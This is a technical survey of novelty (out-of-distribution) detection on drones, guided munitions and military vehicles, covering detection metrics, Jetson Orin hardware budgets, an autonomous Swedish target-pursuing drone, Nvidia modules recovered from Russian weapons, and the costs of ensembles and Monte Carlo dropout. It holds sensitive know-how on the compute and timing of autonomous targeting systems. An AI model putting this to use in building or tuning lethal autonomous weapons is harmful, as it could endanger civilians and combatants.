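# Compute, power and latency limits on novelty detection aboard drones, munitions and military vehicles

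## What a novelty detector does and what limits an onboard computer

Novelty detection means recognising inputs that do not resemble a model's training data. The machine-learning literature usually calls it out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. A novelty detector works alongside a trained neural network. It scores how much each input, such as a frame from a drone's camera, differs from the training data, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. A flag means that nobody should rely on the network's answer for that input. The system can then refer the case to an operator, use another sensor or hold its course.

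Drones, guided munitions and military vehicles use neural networks to find and classify objects, and many run these networks on small computers. The best-known novelty detectors are poorly suited to such computers because they add heavily to the computation already needed for each frame. A deep ensemble runs several separately trained copies of a network and measures their disagreement. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with random units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. A density model is an additional generative network that estimates how probable an input is under the training data. Single-pass detectors add far less computation because they reuse values the network already computes. The practical question is how much reliability a platform loses by using them.

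### Why a network can be confidently wrong

A drone might carry a vehicle detector trained on four classes: truck, bus, van and car. If it flies over a tracked armoured vehicle, a type absent from the training data, the network reduces the image to features, the numbers it computes just before its last layer. The last layer turns these into logits, one raw score per class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all.

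Suppose an ordinary truck produces logits of 9, 5, 4 and 3. Softmax gives "truck" a probability of 0.97. Now suppose the armoured vehicle produces 1, −3, −4 and −5, which is much weaker evidence for every class. Softmax gives "truck" 0.97 again, because only the differences between logits affect the result. The four probabilities must add up to one, and none of them stands for "something else".

Real detectors make this kind of error. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, showed elephants to detectors trained on 20 everyday classes that did not include elephants. Faster R-CNN returned "cow" with a score of 0.96. RetinaNet also returned "cow", at 0.77, even though it scores each class separately and its scores need not add up to one. Many detectors also learn a "background" class for everything that is not of interest, but no training set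 can include examples of everything that belongs in that class. Ward, Borden and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying novel vessel classes with OOD methods*, asked how a classifier of ships in overhead imagery would perform on rare classes with little or no training data.

The mathematics of vision networks also gives a reason to expect high confidence on strange inputs. Most of these networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. As a result, the network applies one linear function in each region of its input space. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that almost any input, scaled up far enough, stays in a single region, where the gaps between logits keep growing and the probability of one class approaches 1. The theorem requires inputs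 that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded, so for camera images it explains a tendency toward high confidence and does not guarantee an error.

An object detector can also fail by not reporting an object. Loukovitis, Karampinis and Voulodimos (2025) note in *Fast Post-Hoc Confidence Fusion for 3-Class Open-Set Aerial Object Detection* that detectors used for drone navigation often suppress unfamiliar objects as well as misnaming them. Many novelty scores are assigned to the boxes that the object detector draws, so an armoured vehicle without a box would get no such score.

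### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A novelty detector computes a score S(x) for an input x and flags x when the score reaches a threshold. *Timing Performance Benchmarking of Out-of-Distribution Detection Algorithms* (Luan, Gu and colleagues, 2023) reports that designers typically choose the threshold so that a large share of familiar inputs, for example 95 percent, pass. Designers have plenty of familiar inputs, which resemble the training data, but nobody has a representative sample of novel ones. With a 95 percent pass rate, 5 percent of familiar inputs are flagged. For a camera running at 20 frames per second, that is one false flag a second on average, though the flags would probably come in bursts because neighbouring frames look alike.

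Two measures of accuracy recur in the literature. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen novel input scores as more novel than a randomly chosen familiar one; a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of novel inputs that the detector wrongly accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of familiar ones.

A detector can have a good AUROC and still accept a large share of novel images as familiar. Suppose twenty familiar images have scores of 1 to 20, one at each whole number, and five novel images score 8.5, 17.5, 22, 25 and 30. There are 100 ways to pair a novel image with a familiar one. The first novel image outscores 8 familiar images, the second outscores 17, and the other three outscore all 20. The novel image therefore scores higher in 85 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.85. To accept 19 of the 20 familiar images,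 the threshold must lie just above 19. Two of the five novel images fall below it, so FPR95 is 40 percent.

FPR95 has a second meaning. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) defines it as above, but *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) sets the threshold to catch 95 percent of the anomalies and reports the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, also counts novel inputs as the positives. In the invented example, catching at least 95 percent of the five novel images means catching all five, which lowers the threshold to 8.5. Twelve of the twenty familiar images then raise a flag, and FPR95 becomes 60 percent.

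Results also depend heavily on the kind of novelty in the test. Near novelty is a new kind of thing that looks much like known ones, such as an unseen variant of a familiar truck. Far novelty is plainly different from anything in training, such as a frame filled with lens glare. Zhang and colleagues test a classifier trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles, using photographs of other objects as near novelty and handwritten digits and surface textures as far novelty. In their largest benchmark, which has 1,000 classes, they could not separate near from far novelty by meaning, so they sorted the test sets by how well existing detectors performed on them and labeled the harder ones near.

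*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) found that object detectors locate near-novel objects more easily than far ones but also mistake them for known classes more often. It also found that AUROC and FPR95, as researchers usually apply them to object detection, leave out objects that the detector fails to detect. In one standard test, a detector trained on road scenes drew no box in 59 percent of the images of novel objects, and those images had no effect on the reported scores.

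### Time, energy and memory

The basic unit of computing work is the forward pass, one run of a network from input to output. The platform makes one for every frame it analyses, with or without a novelty detector. Manufacturers rate processors in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second. A medium-sized drone detector needs about 68 billion operations per pass, so one TOPS would allow about 15 passes a second if the processor never had to wait.

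In practice the processor spends much of its time waiting, mostly for data. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) reports the speed of one drone detector on two boards from Nvidia's Jetson line of small computers. The detector ran at 24.3 frames per second on the board rated at 40 TOPS and at 65.4 on the board rated at 200 TOPS, so five times the rating gave only 2.7 times the speed. Memory capacity determines whether a network fits on the board at all. A network with 20 million weights at 32 bits each takes 80 megabytes, and five such networks take 400. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which numbers move between memory and processor, limits how fast the network can run. Moving those numbers also uses energy. *Energy-Aware Deep Learning on Resource-Constrained Hardware* (Millar, Haddadi and Madhavapeddy, 2025) reports that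 fetching a number from distant memory can take 10 to more than 100 times the energy of an arithmetic operation, so a count of operations is a poor guide to battery life.

Quantisation eases both memory limits by storing and computing a network's numbers at low precision. Using 8-bit integers in place of 32-bit floating-point numbers, for example, cuts the weights to a quarter of their size. Niculescu, Lamberti and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance*, used automated tools to move the navigation network of a 27-gram drone from 16 to 8 bits. The new version used half the memory, ran up to 1.6 times as fast and predicted as accurately as before. Rounding could still make a novelty score less reliable even when accuracy on the main task is unchanged, because the score may depend on small differences in features or logits.

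Watts measure energy use per second, which determines how much power and cooling the computer needs. Joules per frame determine how many frames it can process on a battery charge. In *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring*, Ye and Kyrkou (2026) ran a very small vehicle detector on a Jetson board at several power settings. At 10 watts, a frame took 22.9 milliseconds and 0.229 joules. At 40 watts, it took 10.7 milliseconds and 0.428 joules, less than half the time but nearly twice the energy. They calculated these energy figures by dividing the board's power limit by the frame rate, which overstates the energy whenever the board draws less than its limit.

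Latency is the time from input to result, and the deadline is the last moment at which the result can still change what the platform does. A camera at 60 frames per second delivers an image every 16.7 milliseconds. A computer that processes several images at once, each at a different stage, can keep up with that frame rate even if each image takes longer than 16.7 milliseconds to process. A novelty check run this way may therefore leave the frame rate unchanged but still raise its flag after the deadline.

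A drone that has to stop before an obstacle must react soon enough that the distance it flies before reacting, plus its braking distance, fits within its sensor's range. Krishnan, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *Roofline Model for UAVs*, use a formula that amounts to v·T + v²/(2a) = d, where v is the speed, T the reaction time, a the greatest deceleration and d the distance at which the sensor picks up the obstacle. Their illustrative values are 10 metres for d and 50 metres per second squared for a. With those values, the medium-sized detector that Ye and Kyrkou tested, which needs 87 milliseconds per frame at 10 watts, allows a safe speed of about 28 metres per second. If the drone had to wait for five passes in a row, they would take 433 milliseconds and lower the safe speed to about 17 metres per second.

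Even the slowest frame has to meet the deadline, but most published timings are averages. Luan and colleagues timed 13 novelty detectors by running a whole test set in batches of 32 or 128 images and dividing the total time by the number of images. This is a fair way to rank detectors, but it doesn't show whether one frame in a thousand takes three times as long. The batches also differ from a drone's camera feed, which delivers frames one at a time.

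### Weight, and the need to check on board

Engineers call the physical limits on what a platform can carry SWaP, for size, weight and power. The three are linked because every watt of computing needs battery capacity to supply it and metal to carry away its heat. During a twenty-minute flight, a 30-watt computer uses 10 watt-hours, nearly a fifth of the battery capacity of the test drones used by Krishnan and colleagues. They estimate that this computer also needs a 162-gram heat sink, while a 15-watt one needs 81 grams. Extra weight reduces a drone's acceleration and therefore the maximum speed from which it can stop safely. In their model, adding 50 grams of payload lowered one drone's safe speed from 2.13 to 1.58 metres per second, while a further 50 grams made almost no difference. The model's error in flight tests was between 5 and 10 percent. On the drone used by Niculescu and colleagues,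 memory and processor speed were tighter limits than power, as computing took less than 1.6 percent of the power budget.

Sending the images to a larger computer elsewhere would avoid much of this, and it can be worthwhile where the link is good. In *Cloud, Edge, or Split?* (2026), a drone running a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, used about 26 joules for computing per request when the whole model ran on board, and about 15 when a server ran the language part. Military platforms often cannot count on the link, because opponents jam radio, terrain blocks it, and a munition in its final seconds may have no time for a round trip. For very small drones, Niculescu and colleagues also list delay that confines them to within a few tens of metres of the base station, noise in the transmitted data, eavesdropping, and the radio's own power use. A novelty check that depends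 on the link stops when the link fails, and the onboard network goes on classifying without it.

### Kinds of evidence

Whether a detector that needs little computation is good enough for a given platform depends partly on hardware and partly on accuracy, and no single kind of study covers both well. Product documents and captured or dismantled hardware show which computer a system carries, but seldom how much of its time is free. Counting a method's passes, weights and stored numbers shows how its demands grow on any machine, but not how many milliseconds it takes. Bench timing measures that, though only for one board, one network and one power setting. Accuracy experiments measure how many novel inputs a detector misses, and their results apply to a battlefield only as far as the test images resemble what the platform would meet there. Trials on moving machines are the only direct evidence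 that a flag arrives in time amid vibration, heat and competing software. They are expensive, so they tend to cover few runs and few kinds of novelty.

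## What computers drones, munitions and vehicles carry

Several drones and munitions are publicly known to carry a module from Nvidia's Jetson Orin family. The smaller modules are circuit boards of about 7 by 4.5 centimetres. Each holds memory, a general-purpose processor, and a graphics processor (GPU) that runs the neural networks. A Swedish company has flown one on an autonomous drone, and Ukrainian investigators have recovered others from Russian weapons. The US military wants AI aboard small reconnaissance drones to use less power than these modules usually draw.

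### The Jetson Orin family

Nvidia sells the modules in several sizes. Each has a set of power modes that cap how much power the module draws by slowing it down.

| Module | Rated speed (TOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orin Nano 4GB | 34 | 4 GB | 51 GB/s | 7–25 W |
| Orin Nano 8GB | 67 | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 7–25 W |
| Orin NX 16GB | 157 | 16 GB | 102 GB/s | 10–40 W |
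| AGX Orin 64GB | 275 | 64 GB | 205 GB/s | 15–60 W |
| AGX Orin Industrial | 248 | 64 GB | 205 GB/s | 15–75 W |

Rated speeds overstate some of the differences between these computers. The Orin NX 16GB has 2.3 times the rated speed of the Orin Nano 8GB but the same memory bandwidth, so a network limited by memory bandwidth would speed up by much less. For novelty detection, the Orin NX has a clear advantage in its separate deep-learning accelerators, which can run a second network without occupying the GPU. The Orin Nano has none, so a second network must share the GPU with the first or run much more slowly on the general-purpose processor.

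In August 2026 Nvidia (2026) announced a successor, the Orin Nano 2, for the first half of 2027. Its rating of 78 TOPS is only 16 percent above the current module's, but Nvidia expects it to run networks twice as fast because of better arithmetic units and higher memory bandwidth. Nvidia also expects it to match its predecessor's performance with 40 percent less power in the 15-watt mode. The announcement does not list the networks behind these figures, and a small drone detector could gain more or less. The delivery company Wing already flies the current Orin Nano and plans to evaluate the new one. Ryan (2026) points out in *Wing To Evaluate New Nvidia AI For Delivery Drones* that neither company has said the new module will increase range or endurance.

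### What an object detector already uses

A drone has to run its object detector before it can use any time or power on a novelty check. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* gives latency and peak power for six small detectors on an Orin Nano 8GB. All six belong to the YOLO family, which finds and classifies the objects in an image in a single pass. Each detector ran at 16-bit precision on one image at a time, for 1,000 passes after a warm-up. The table lists five of the six. Accuracy is measured on drone photographs of Chinese cities as mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises with correct detections and falls with false ones. The last column multiplies latency by peak power, so it somewhat overstates the energy used.

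| Detector | Accuracy | Latency | Frames per second | Peak power | Energy per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5n | 27.4 | 24.1 ms | 41.5 | 8.2 W | 0.20 J |
| YOLO11n | 32.2 | 26.8 ms | 37.3 | 8.9 W | 0.24 J |
| YOLOv10n | 31.8 | 31.2 ms | 32.1 | 9.8 W | 0.31 J |
| YOLOv8n | 32.1 | 33.7 ms | 29.7 | 10.1 W | 0.34 J |
| LAF-YOLOv10 | 35.1 | 41.2 ms | 24.3 | 11.4 W | 0.47 J |

LAF-YOLOv10 is the most accurate and the slowest. It exceeds the 20 frames per second that its developers cite as the usual minimum for flight below 30 kilometres per hour, but it is too slow to process every frame from a camera that delivers 30 per second. On such a camera, YOLOv5n would leave about 9 milliseconds free per frame, but it is nearly 8 points less accurate. The time available for novelty detection therefore depends partly on how much accuracy the designers will give up in the main detector.

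On the larger AGX Orin, the same detectors ran 2.6 to 2.9 times as fast and drew a peak of 18.6 to 24.8 watts. Speed rose more than power, so each frame took roughly a sixth to a quarter less energy. A bigger computer can be more efficient if the platform can power and cool it and has enough frames to keep it busy.

The developers worked with an older Orin Nano specification of 40 TOPS and a 15-watt limit. These detectors would probably run faster and draw more power in the 25-watt mode that Nvidia now offers.

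### An autonomous drone with 3 milliseconds to spare

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a drone that has to work at about this speed. Scaleout, a Swedish software company, tested it at Karlskoga in south-central Sweden, in heavy fog at −18 °C, which the company calls arctic conditions. The drone searched for missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles, chose a target and pursued it without an operator.

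The drone's onboard Orin Nano ran YOLOv8 Nano, listed as YOLOv8n in the table above. The camera delivered 30 frames per second, and the drone flew at roughly 20 metres per second, more than twice the speed LAF-YOLOv10's developers assumed. Scaleout set a latency target of 30 milliseconds because the error in a target's estimated position grows with both speed and delay. It reports that latency stayed at about 30 milliseconds throughout the demonstration.

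At 30 frames per second, a new image arrives every 33.3 milliseconds. Scaleout's reported processing time leaves 3.3 milliseconds, a tenth of that interval, for other GPU work and for any frame that runs late. The same network took 33.7 milliseconds in a bench test on the same kind of board, which suggests that Scaleout's figure is realistic. The comparison is only approximate because Scaleout does not give its image size, numerical precision or power mode.

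A second run of the network would not fit into that gap, but a small calculation on numbers the network has already produced might. The general-purpose processor could do it while the GPU starts on the next image. Halving the frame rate would free another 33 milliseconds per frame, but the drone's steering loop, which runs 30 to 50 times a second, would then get a new detection only every second or third cycle.

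Each detection consists of a class, a box, a confidence score and a timestamp. The drone's software averages successive estimates of a target's position, giving more weight to the confident ones. After losing a target, it resumes the pursuit once a new detection passes a confidence threshold. Scaleout mentions no novelty detector, and neither step would reject an unfamiliar vehicle that the network classified with high confidence.

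It would also distort the distance estimate. The drone has no range sensor for this purpose and works out distance from the known size of the class it has assigned:

distance = focal length × true length ÷ length in the image

If the network mistook a 6-metre truck for a 12-metre launcher, the drone would estimate its distance as twice the real value. Averaging over many frames would not remove the error, because it would be the same in every frame.

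Scaleout acknowledges that camouflage and new target classes will degrade the model. To address this, ground stations retrain the model on what their own units have recorded, then share the updates with other units. Retraining helps only after the new type has entered the training data. On the first encounter, a drone without a novelty detector can rely only on the confidence score. Scaleout's drone may have had a detector that the article left out for brevity or secrecy.

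### Reconnaissance drones with 2 to 5 watts

Some small drones have far less power available but more time. In August 2026, DARPA, the US military's research agency, issued *Semantically-Aware ISR* (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), a call for proposals from small businesses. DARPA wants software that picks out the important parts of a drone's video and sends only those, because jamming can cut a radio link to a few kilobits per second.

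The call covers the two lightest of the US military's five classes of drone. Group 1 includes the Raven and the Puma, which carry video cameras for soldiers on foot. DARPA says their payloads have less than 10 watts available for computing. Group 2 drones such as the ScanEagle have somewhat more. The new system may draw at most 5 additional watts in interim tests, and the final target is an average of 2 watts, excluding the camera and radio.

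DARPA names several kinds of suitable chip:

- the Jetson Orin Nano in its low-power modes
- the Hailo-8L and the Coral Edge TPU, small chips built specifically to run neural networks
- AMD's Kintex UltraScale+ chips, whose circuits engineers can rewire for a particular task
- Arm Cortex-M microcontrollers, for simple logical operations.

The Orin Nano is hard to fit within these limits. Its lowest power mode is 7 watts, and even YOLOv5n drew a peak of 8.2 watts on it. It could still qualify if it ran only part of the time, or if the drone already carried one for other purposes, since the limits apply to added power.

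The time limits are much looser than Scaleout's. DARPA allows 500 milliseconds from camera frame to transmitted result and aims for 250. A system running at 2 watts for the whole 250 milliseconds would use 0.5 joules per image. One pass of YOLOv8n on the Orin Nano took up to 0.34 joules, so a second pass at that level would exceed the energy budget even though there was ample time for it. A novelty detector that suits the pursuing drone, which runs out of time first, may not suit the reconnaissance drone, which runs out of energy first.

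DARPA requires every transmission to carry a confidence, an uncertainty and a short record of the evidence behind it. The system should also find relevant regions when the object's category is unknown, and the objectives include at least one scenario and two tasks that DARPA withholds until testing. But the performance targets do not measure whether the stated uncertainty is accurate or how often the system detects that an input is unfamiliar. A system could perform well in a withheld scenario without recognising it as new, or perform badly while reporting low uncertainty.

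All these figures are requirements, and nobody has yet shown that a prototype can meet them. Proposals closed on September 23, 2026, and DARPA expects measurements of power, heat and memory on embedded hardware nine months into each project. The call excludes weapon release and lethal engagement, and it doesn't include what DARPA would require of an armed system. A missed novelty on such an unarmed drone would mislead an operator or waste scarce bandwidth.

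### Computers recovered from Russian weapons

Most of the public evidence about computers in munitions comes from wreckage. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026), an official statement of August 12, reported a Jetson Orin module in the S-71 Monochrome, a new air-launched Russian cruise missile. The agency said only that the module "may indicate" the use of artificial intelligence. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* identifies the part as an Orin NX 16GB, which has more than twice the rated speed of the module on Scaleout's drone. Dovhaniuk's *A microcomputer was discovered in the new Russian Monochrome missile* reports that the agency's database lists the module as made in March 2025.

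The evidence about the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, is more detailed because investigators could read its software. The New York Times reported on August 24 that an autonomous Molniya had killed three civilians near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6. According to Meduza's summary of that investigation, *NYT* (2026), Ukrainian experts found a camera and a Jetson Orin computer in the wreckage of this and similar drones, but no antenna for contact with an operator. The computer was unencrypted, so the experts could see stored images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code showing which kinds of target it was trained to recognise. They believe that an operator sets a destination, such as a gas station, and that the drone then picks the final target itself, such as a propane tank.

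This account depends largely on Ukrainian officials and the experts who worked with them. Reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026) adds that Nvidia confirmed to the newspaper that the photographed modules were Jetson Orins. *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (DroneXL, 2026) reports that the drone failed to get around an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there, so the deaths are not clear evidence of a recognition error.

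DroneXL lists four families of Russian weapon that carry a Jetson Orin. Its claim about the cruise missile traces back to the official statement, and its claim about the Molniya to the newspaper's investigation. Ukrainian intelligence had already described the module in a third weapon, the V2U attack drone, in June 2025. For the fourth, a version of the Shahed drone known as the MS001, DroneXL refers only to Ukrainian military and intelligence reporting in general. Jackson, a lawyer who writes about the supply of these parts, found nine Nvidia entries among the 6,377 component records in Ukraine's official database in November 2026. They cover seven types of weapon and include chips that predate the Orin family. Each entry describes a component, so the entries can't be used to count the weapons that carry Nvidia parts.

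Other drones carry cheaper computers. *Ukranian Drones*, a press account of Ukraine's arms makers, reports that drones with autonomous functions often use off-the-shelf microcomputers such as the Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist board that runs neural networks far more slowly than a Jetson.

Saving energy matters less for a weapon that flies once than for a reconnaissance drone, which has to stay in the air. The weapon is more likely to be limited by price, the other work its computer has to do, and the seconds left once a target comes into view. A novelty flag is also harder to use on a Molniya, which has no antenna and so cannot send doubtful cases to a person. The detector would help only if the software could do something else, such as choose a different target or break off the attack.

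Meduza notes that both sides in the war have so far used machine vision at scale only in the last stage of an attack, to lock onto a target that an operator has chosen. The operator has already judged what the object is, so the software mainly has to keep following it. Novelty detection matters more when the software makes that judgement itself.

### Ground vehicles

A ground vehicle has an engine to generate electricity and can carry a much larger computer. The AGX Orin Industrial draws up to 75 watts and has memory that corrects its own errors. The largest module in Nvidia's newer Thor family, the T5000, has 128 gigabytes of memory and performs up to 2,070 teraflops (trillions of floating-point operations per second) at 130 watts, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), while the T4000 performs 1,200 at about 70 watts. In July 2026 Nvidia announced two smaller versions for early 2027. The T3000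 offers 865 teraflops and 32 gigabytes at roughly half the T5000's power, and the T2000 offers 400 teraflops and 16 gigabytes.

Nvidia quotes these speeds for 4-bit numbers, so they are not directly comparable with the Orin ratings. Memory bandwidth again grows more slowly than arithmetic speed. The T3000 moves 273 gigabytes per second, only a third more than the AGX Orin.

A vehicle may also have more images to process. The AGX Orin accepts six cameras directly, which at 30 frames per second produce 180 images a second. In the bench test, it ran YOLOv8n on 78 images a second. Processing images in batches and using the separate accelerators would raise that number, but a vehicle with cameras covering every direction at once could have as little time to spare per image as a small drone. However, designers can add a second computer to a vehicle, whereas the added computer would shorten a Raven's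 flight time.

These specifications show which computers a designer could choose. Nvidia's announcements mention warehouse robots, humanoids and delivery drones but no military ground vehicles, and there is little public evidence of which computers those vehicles carry.

### Gaps in the public evidence

The Orin NX in the Russian missile could be running at 10 watts or 40, with one network or several. Scaleout is unusual in publishing a network, a frame rate and a latency together, which is enough to estimate the time left over in each frame, but it does not report power. The bench figures for the Orin Nano were measured on a computer running only one detector, without flight software.

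Recovered hardware is also a skewed sample. Ukraine publishes its findings to help enforce sanctions, so its database concentrates on foreign parts in Russian weapons and would not show a Russian-made processor or the computers in Ukrainian and Western munitions. The choice of part may also not reflect what the weapon needs. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that Nvidia's module is not sold in Russia but is available on resale markets, and a designer who buys there has to take what is in stock.

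It is unknown whether any of these weapons checks for novel inputs. The Molniya offers the best chance of finding out, because Ukrainian experts have its code and could see whether the software rejects objects unlike its training data. Public accounts of the code mention only the targets it looks for. Developers have a reason to keep such a check secret, because an opponent who knew what triggers it could set it off with decoys or camouflage.

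## Why ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and density models are expensive

Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and density models usually need far more time than the 3 milliseconds or so that Scaleout's pursuing drone had left over in each frame. A designer can estimate the extra computation before building anything, from the number of passes a method makes and how much of the network each pass covers.

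### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed deep ensembles as a simpler alternative to Bayesian neural networks, which treat each weight as a range of possible values instead of a single number. They train several networks of the same design and recommend five as a default. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the whole training set in a different random order, which is enough to lead the networks to different solutions. Giving each network its own random sample of the data, as is common in other ensembles, made the results worse.

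On the platform, every network processes the same image. The ensemble's prediction is the average of their probabilities:

p̄ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_K) / K

The networks usually agree on familiar inputs, because training pushed them all towards the same answers. Training does not push them towards any particular answer for a novel input, so they are more likely to disagree. Mutual information is a common measure of that disagreement. It depends on entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share:

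H(p) = −Σ p ln p

mutual information = H(p̄) − average of H(p₁), …, H(p_K)

Suppose two networks classify vehicles as "truck" or "bus". For a blurred image of an ordinary vehicle, both give each class a probability of 0.5. The average is also 0.5 for each class, with an entropy of 0.693. Each network's own entropy is also 0.693. The mutual information is the difference, which is zero because the networks make the same prediction, even though the image is ambiguous.

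For an armoured vehicle, one network gives "truck" 0.9 and "bus" 0.1, and the other gives the reverse. The average is again 0.5 for each class, with an entropy of 0.693, but each network's own entropy is only 0.325, which leaves a mutual information of 0.368. Both images have the same averaged prediction, so only the mutual information separates them. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used the entropy of the average in their tests on unseen classes. They used a disagreement score, equal to K times the mutual information, to find images on which the networks differed.

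Nearly all the computation is in the K passes. With five networks and four classes, calculating the score takes about two dozen logarithms per object, while one pass of LAF-YOLOv10, the most accurate of the small drone detectors timed on the Orin Nano, takes 9 billion operations.

If the K networks in an ensemble run one after another, time and energy grow about K-fold. Weight memory grows exactly K-fold, because the networks share no weights. The memory for intermediate results need not grow, since each network can reuse the space the previous one used. Running the networks side by side can save time if the processor has idle capacity, but then each network needs its own memory for intermediate results. *The Benefit of the Doubt* (Qendro, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) describes the choice as a linear increase in either latency or memory.

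Fitting the weights in memory is rarely the problem for small detectors. LAF-YOLOv10 has 2.3 million weights, which take 4.6 megabytes at 16 bits each. An ensemble of five would take 23 megabytes of the Orin Nano's 8 gigabytes. A microcontroller might not have room for even one copy.

Object detectors, unlike classifiers, also require the software to decide which boxes show the same object before it can compare the class probabilities. Five detectors may each draw a slightly different box around the same vehicle, or one of them may draw none. Matching the boxes takes little time when few objects are in view.

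With an ensemble, Scaleout's ground stations would also have to train and distribute K networks instead of one for every update to the drone's model.

Fewer than five networks may be enough. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that one network misclassified 22.2 percent of the images, two networks 20.5 percent, five 19.1 percent and ten 18.7 percent. Adding the second network gave about half of the improvement from using ten. Each further network needs as much computation as the last but reduces the error less. These error rates are for familiar classes, however, and the best number of networks for novelty detection could be different.

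### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a training technique that sets a random selection of units to zero at each step, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally switch it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on and proved that a network with dropout before every layer of weights approximates a Bayesian model called a deep Gaussian process. In practice, the platform runs the same image through the network T times with dropout on, then averages the answers and measures their spread. The mutual-information formula still applies, with T passes in place of K networks.

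"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" reports a test on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The test used an image of the digit 1 rotated in 12 steps, and ran each version through the network 100 times with dropout active. As the image rotated, the predicted digit changed from 1 to 5 and then to 7. For the images in the middle of the sequence, the logits of competing digits varied so much between passes that their ranges overlapped. A single pass could still give one digit a high probability, so the instability was visible only across repeated passes.

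Monte Carlo dropout needs only one set of weights, so it avoids the ensemble's extra storage. Its running time depends on where in the network dropout begins. Layers before that point produce the same result on every pass, so the computer can run them once and save the result. If r is the share of the computation that comes after the first dropout layer, the early part costs 1 − r and the late part costs r on each of T passes:

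relative cost = (1 − r) + T·r

| Share repeated (r) | 10 passes | 30 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 2.45 | 5.95 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 9.7 | 30.7 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 100 |

Ma and Kaewell (2020), in *Fast Monte Carlo Dropout and Error Correction for Radio Transmitter Classification*, used this shortcut to recognise radio transmitters from their signals. They trained a network on 44 transmitters and held back four others as unknowns. A signal counted as unknown if the highest class probability, averaged over all passes, fell below a threshold. The layers before dropout took about 25 times as long as those after it, so r was about 0.04. But they made 500 passes, which by the formula still takes about 20 times the work of a single pass.

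Measurements on a small computer roughly agree with the formula. In *On Efficient Uncertainty Estimation for Resource-Constrained Mobile Applications* (Rock, Azevedo and colleagues, 2021), three complete dropout passes took about three times as long as one. Sharing the early layers cut this to 1.6 times, which implies an r of about 0.3.

A small r reduces computation, but it also limits how the passes can differ. With dropout only in the last layer, every pass starts from the same features. If the network gives an armoured vehicle features much like a truck's, the passes will tend to classify it as a truck, however many are run.

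Fan, Ferianc and colleagues (2021), in *High-Performance FPGA-based Accelerator for Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested this trade-off on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. They fed random noise to a ten-class classifier and measured the entropy of its averaged prediction (maximum 2.30). Higher entropy was better because noise belongs to none of the classes.

| Layers with dropout | Passes | Time | Entropy on noise | Accuracy on familiar images |
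|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 3 | 0.47 ms | 0.36 | 92.8% |
| Last layer | 8 | 0.50 ms | 0.38 | 92.9% |
| Last two-thirds | 3 | 1.20 ms | 1.05 | 90.0% |
| Last half | 100 | 32.0 ms | 1.27 | 91.1% |

Extending dropout to more layers had a much larger effect than adding passes in the last layer, but it also made the network less accurate on familiar images. The entropy figures varied by about 0.26 between repeated experiments, so the difference between 1.05 and 1.27 may be due to chance. Random noise is also extremely unlike the familiar images, and results for an unfamiliar vehicle could differ.

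The timings imply that the last half of the layers took roughly 70 percent of the time for a pass, so the number of layers is a poor basis for estimating r. *Tiny Deep Ensemble* (Ahmed, Hefenbrock and Tahoori, 2024) points out that the later layers of image networks also hold far more weights than the early ones. Repeating only the later layers can therefore mean fetching most of the weights again.

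*MC-CIM* (2021) describes a chip that avoids some of the repeated work in Monte Carlo dropout by using the overlap between one pass and the next. It keeps the previous sum for a layer, adds the contributions of units that have switched on, and subtracts those of units that have switched off. In a small example with ten inputs, ten outputs and 100 passes, this reduced the arithmetic to about 52 percent of the original amount. The saving applies where a layer's input values stay the same between passes except for the dropped units, which is generally true only of the first layer after dropout begins. An ordinary GPU would probably save less because it works best on large, regular blocks of numbers.

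### Why researchers use anything from 10 to 100 passes

Each dropout pass is a random sample, so the average and spread over T passes are estimates. Their random error shrinks only with the square root of T, so halving it takes four times as many passes. If the probability of "truck" varies between passes with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average has a typical error of 0.063 after 10 passes, 0.037 after 30 and 0.020 after 100.

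The spread is harder to estimate than the average. If the values follow a bell curve, an estimate of their standard deviation is typically off by about 24 percent with 10 passes, 13 percent with 30 and 7 percent with 100.

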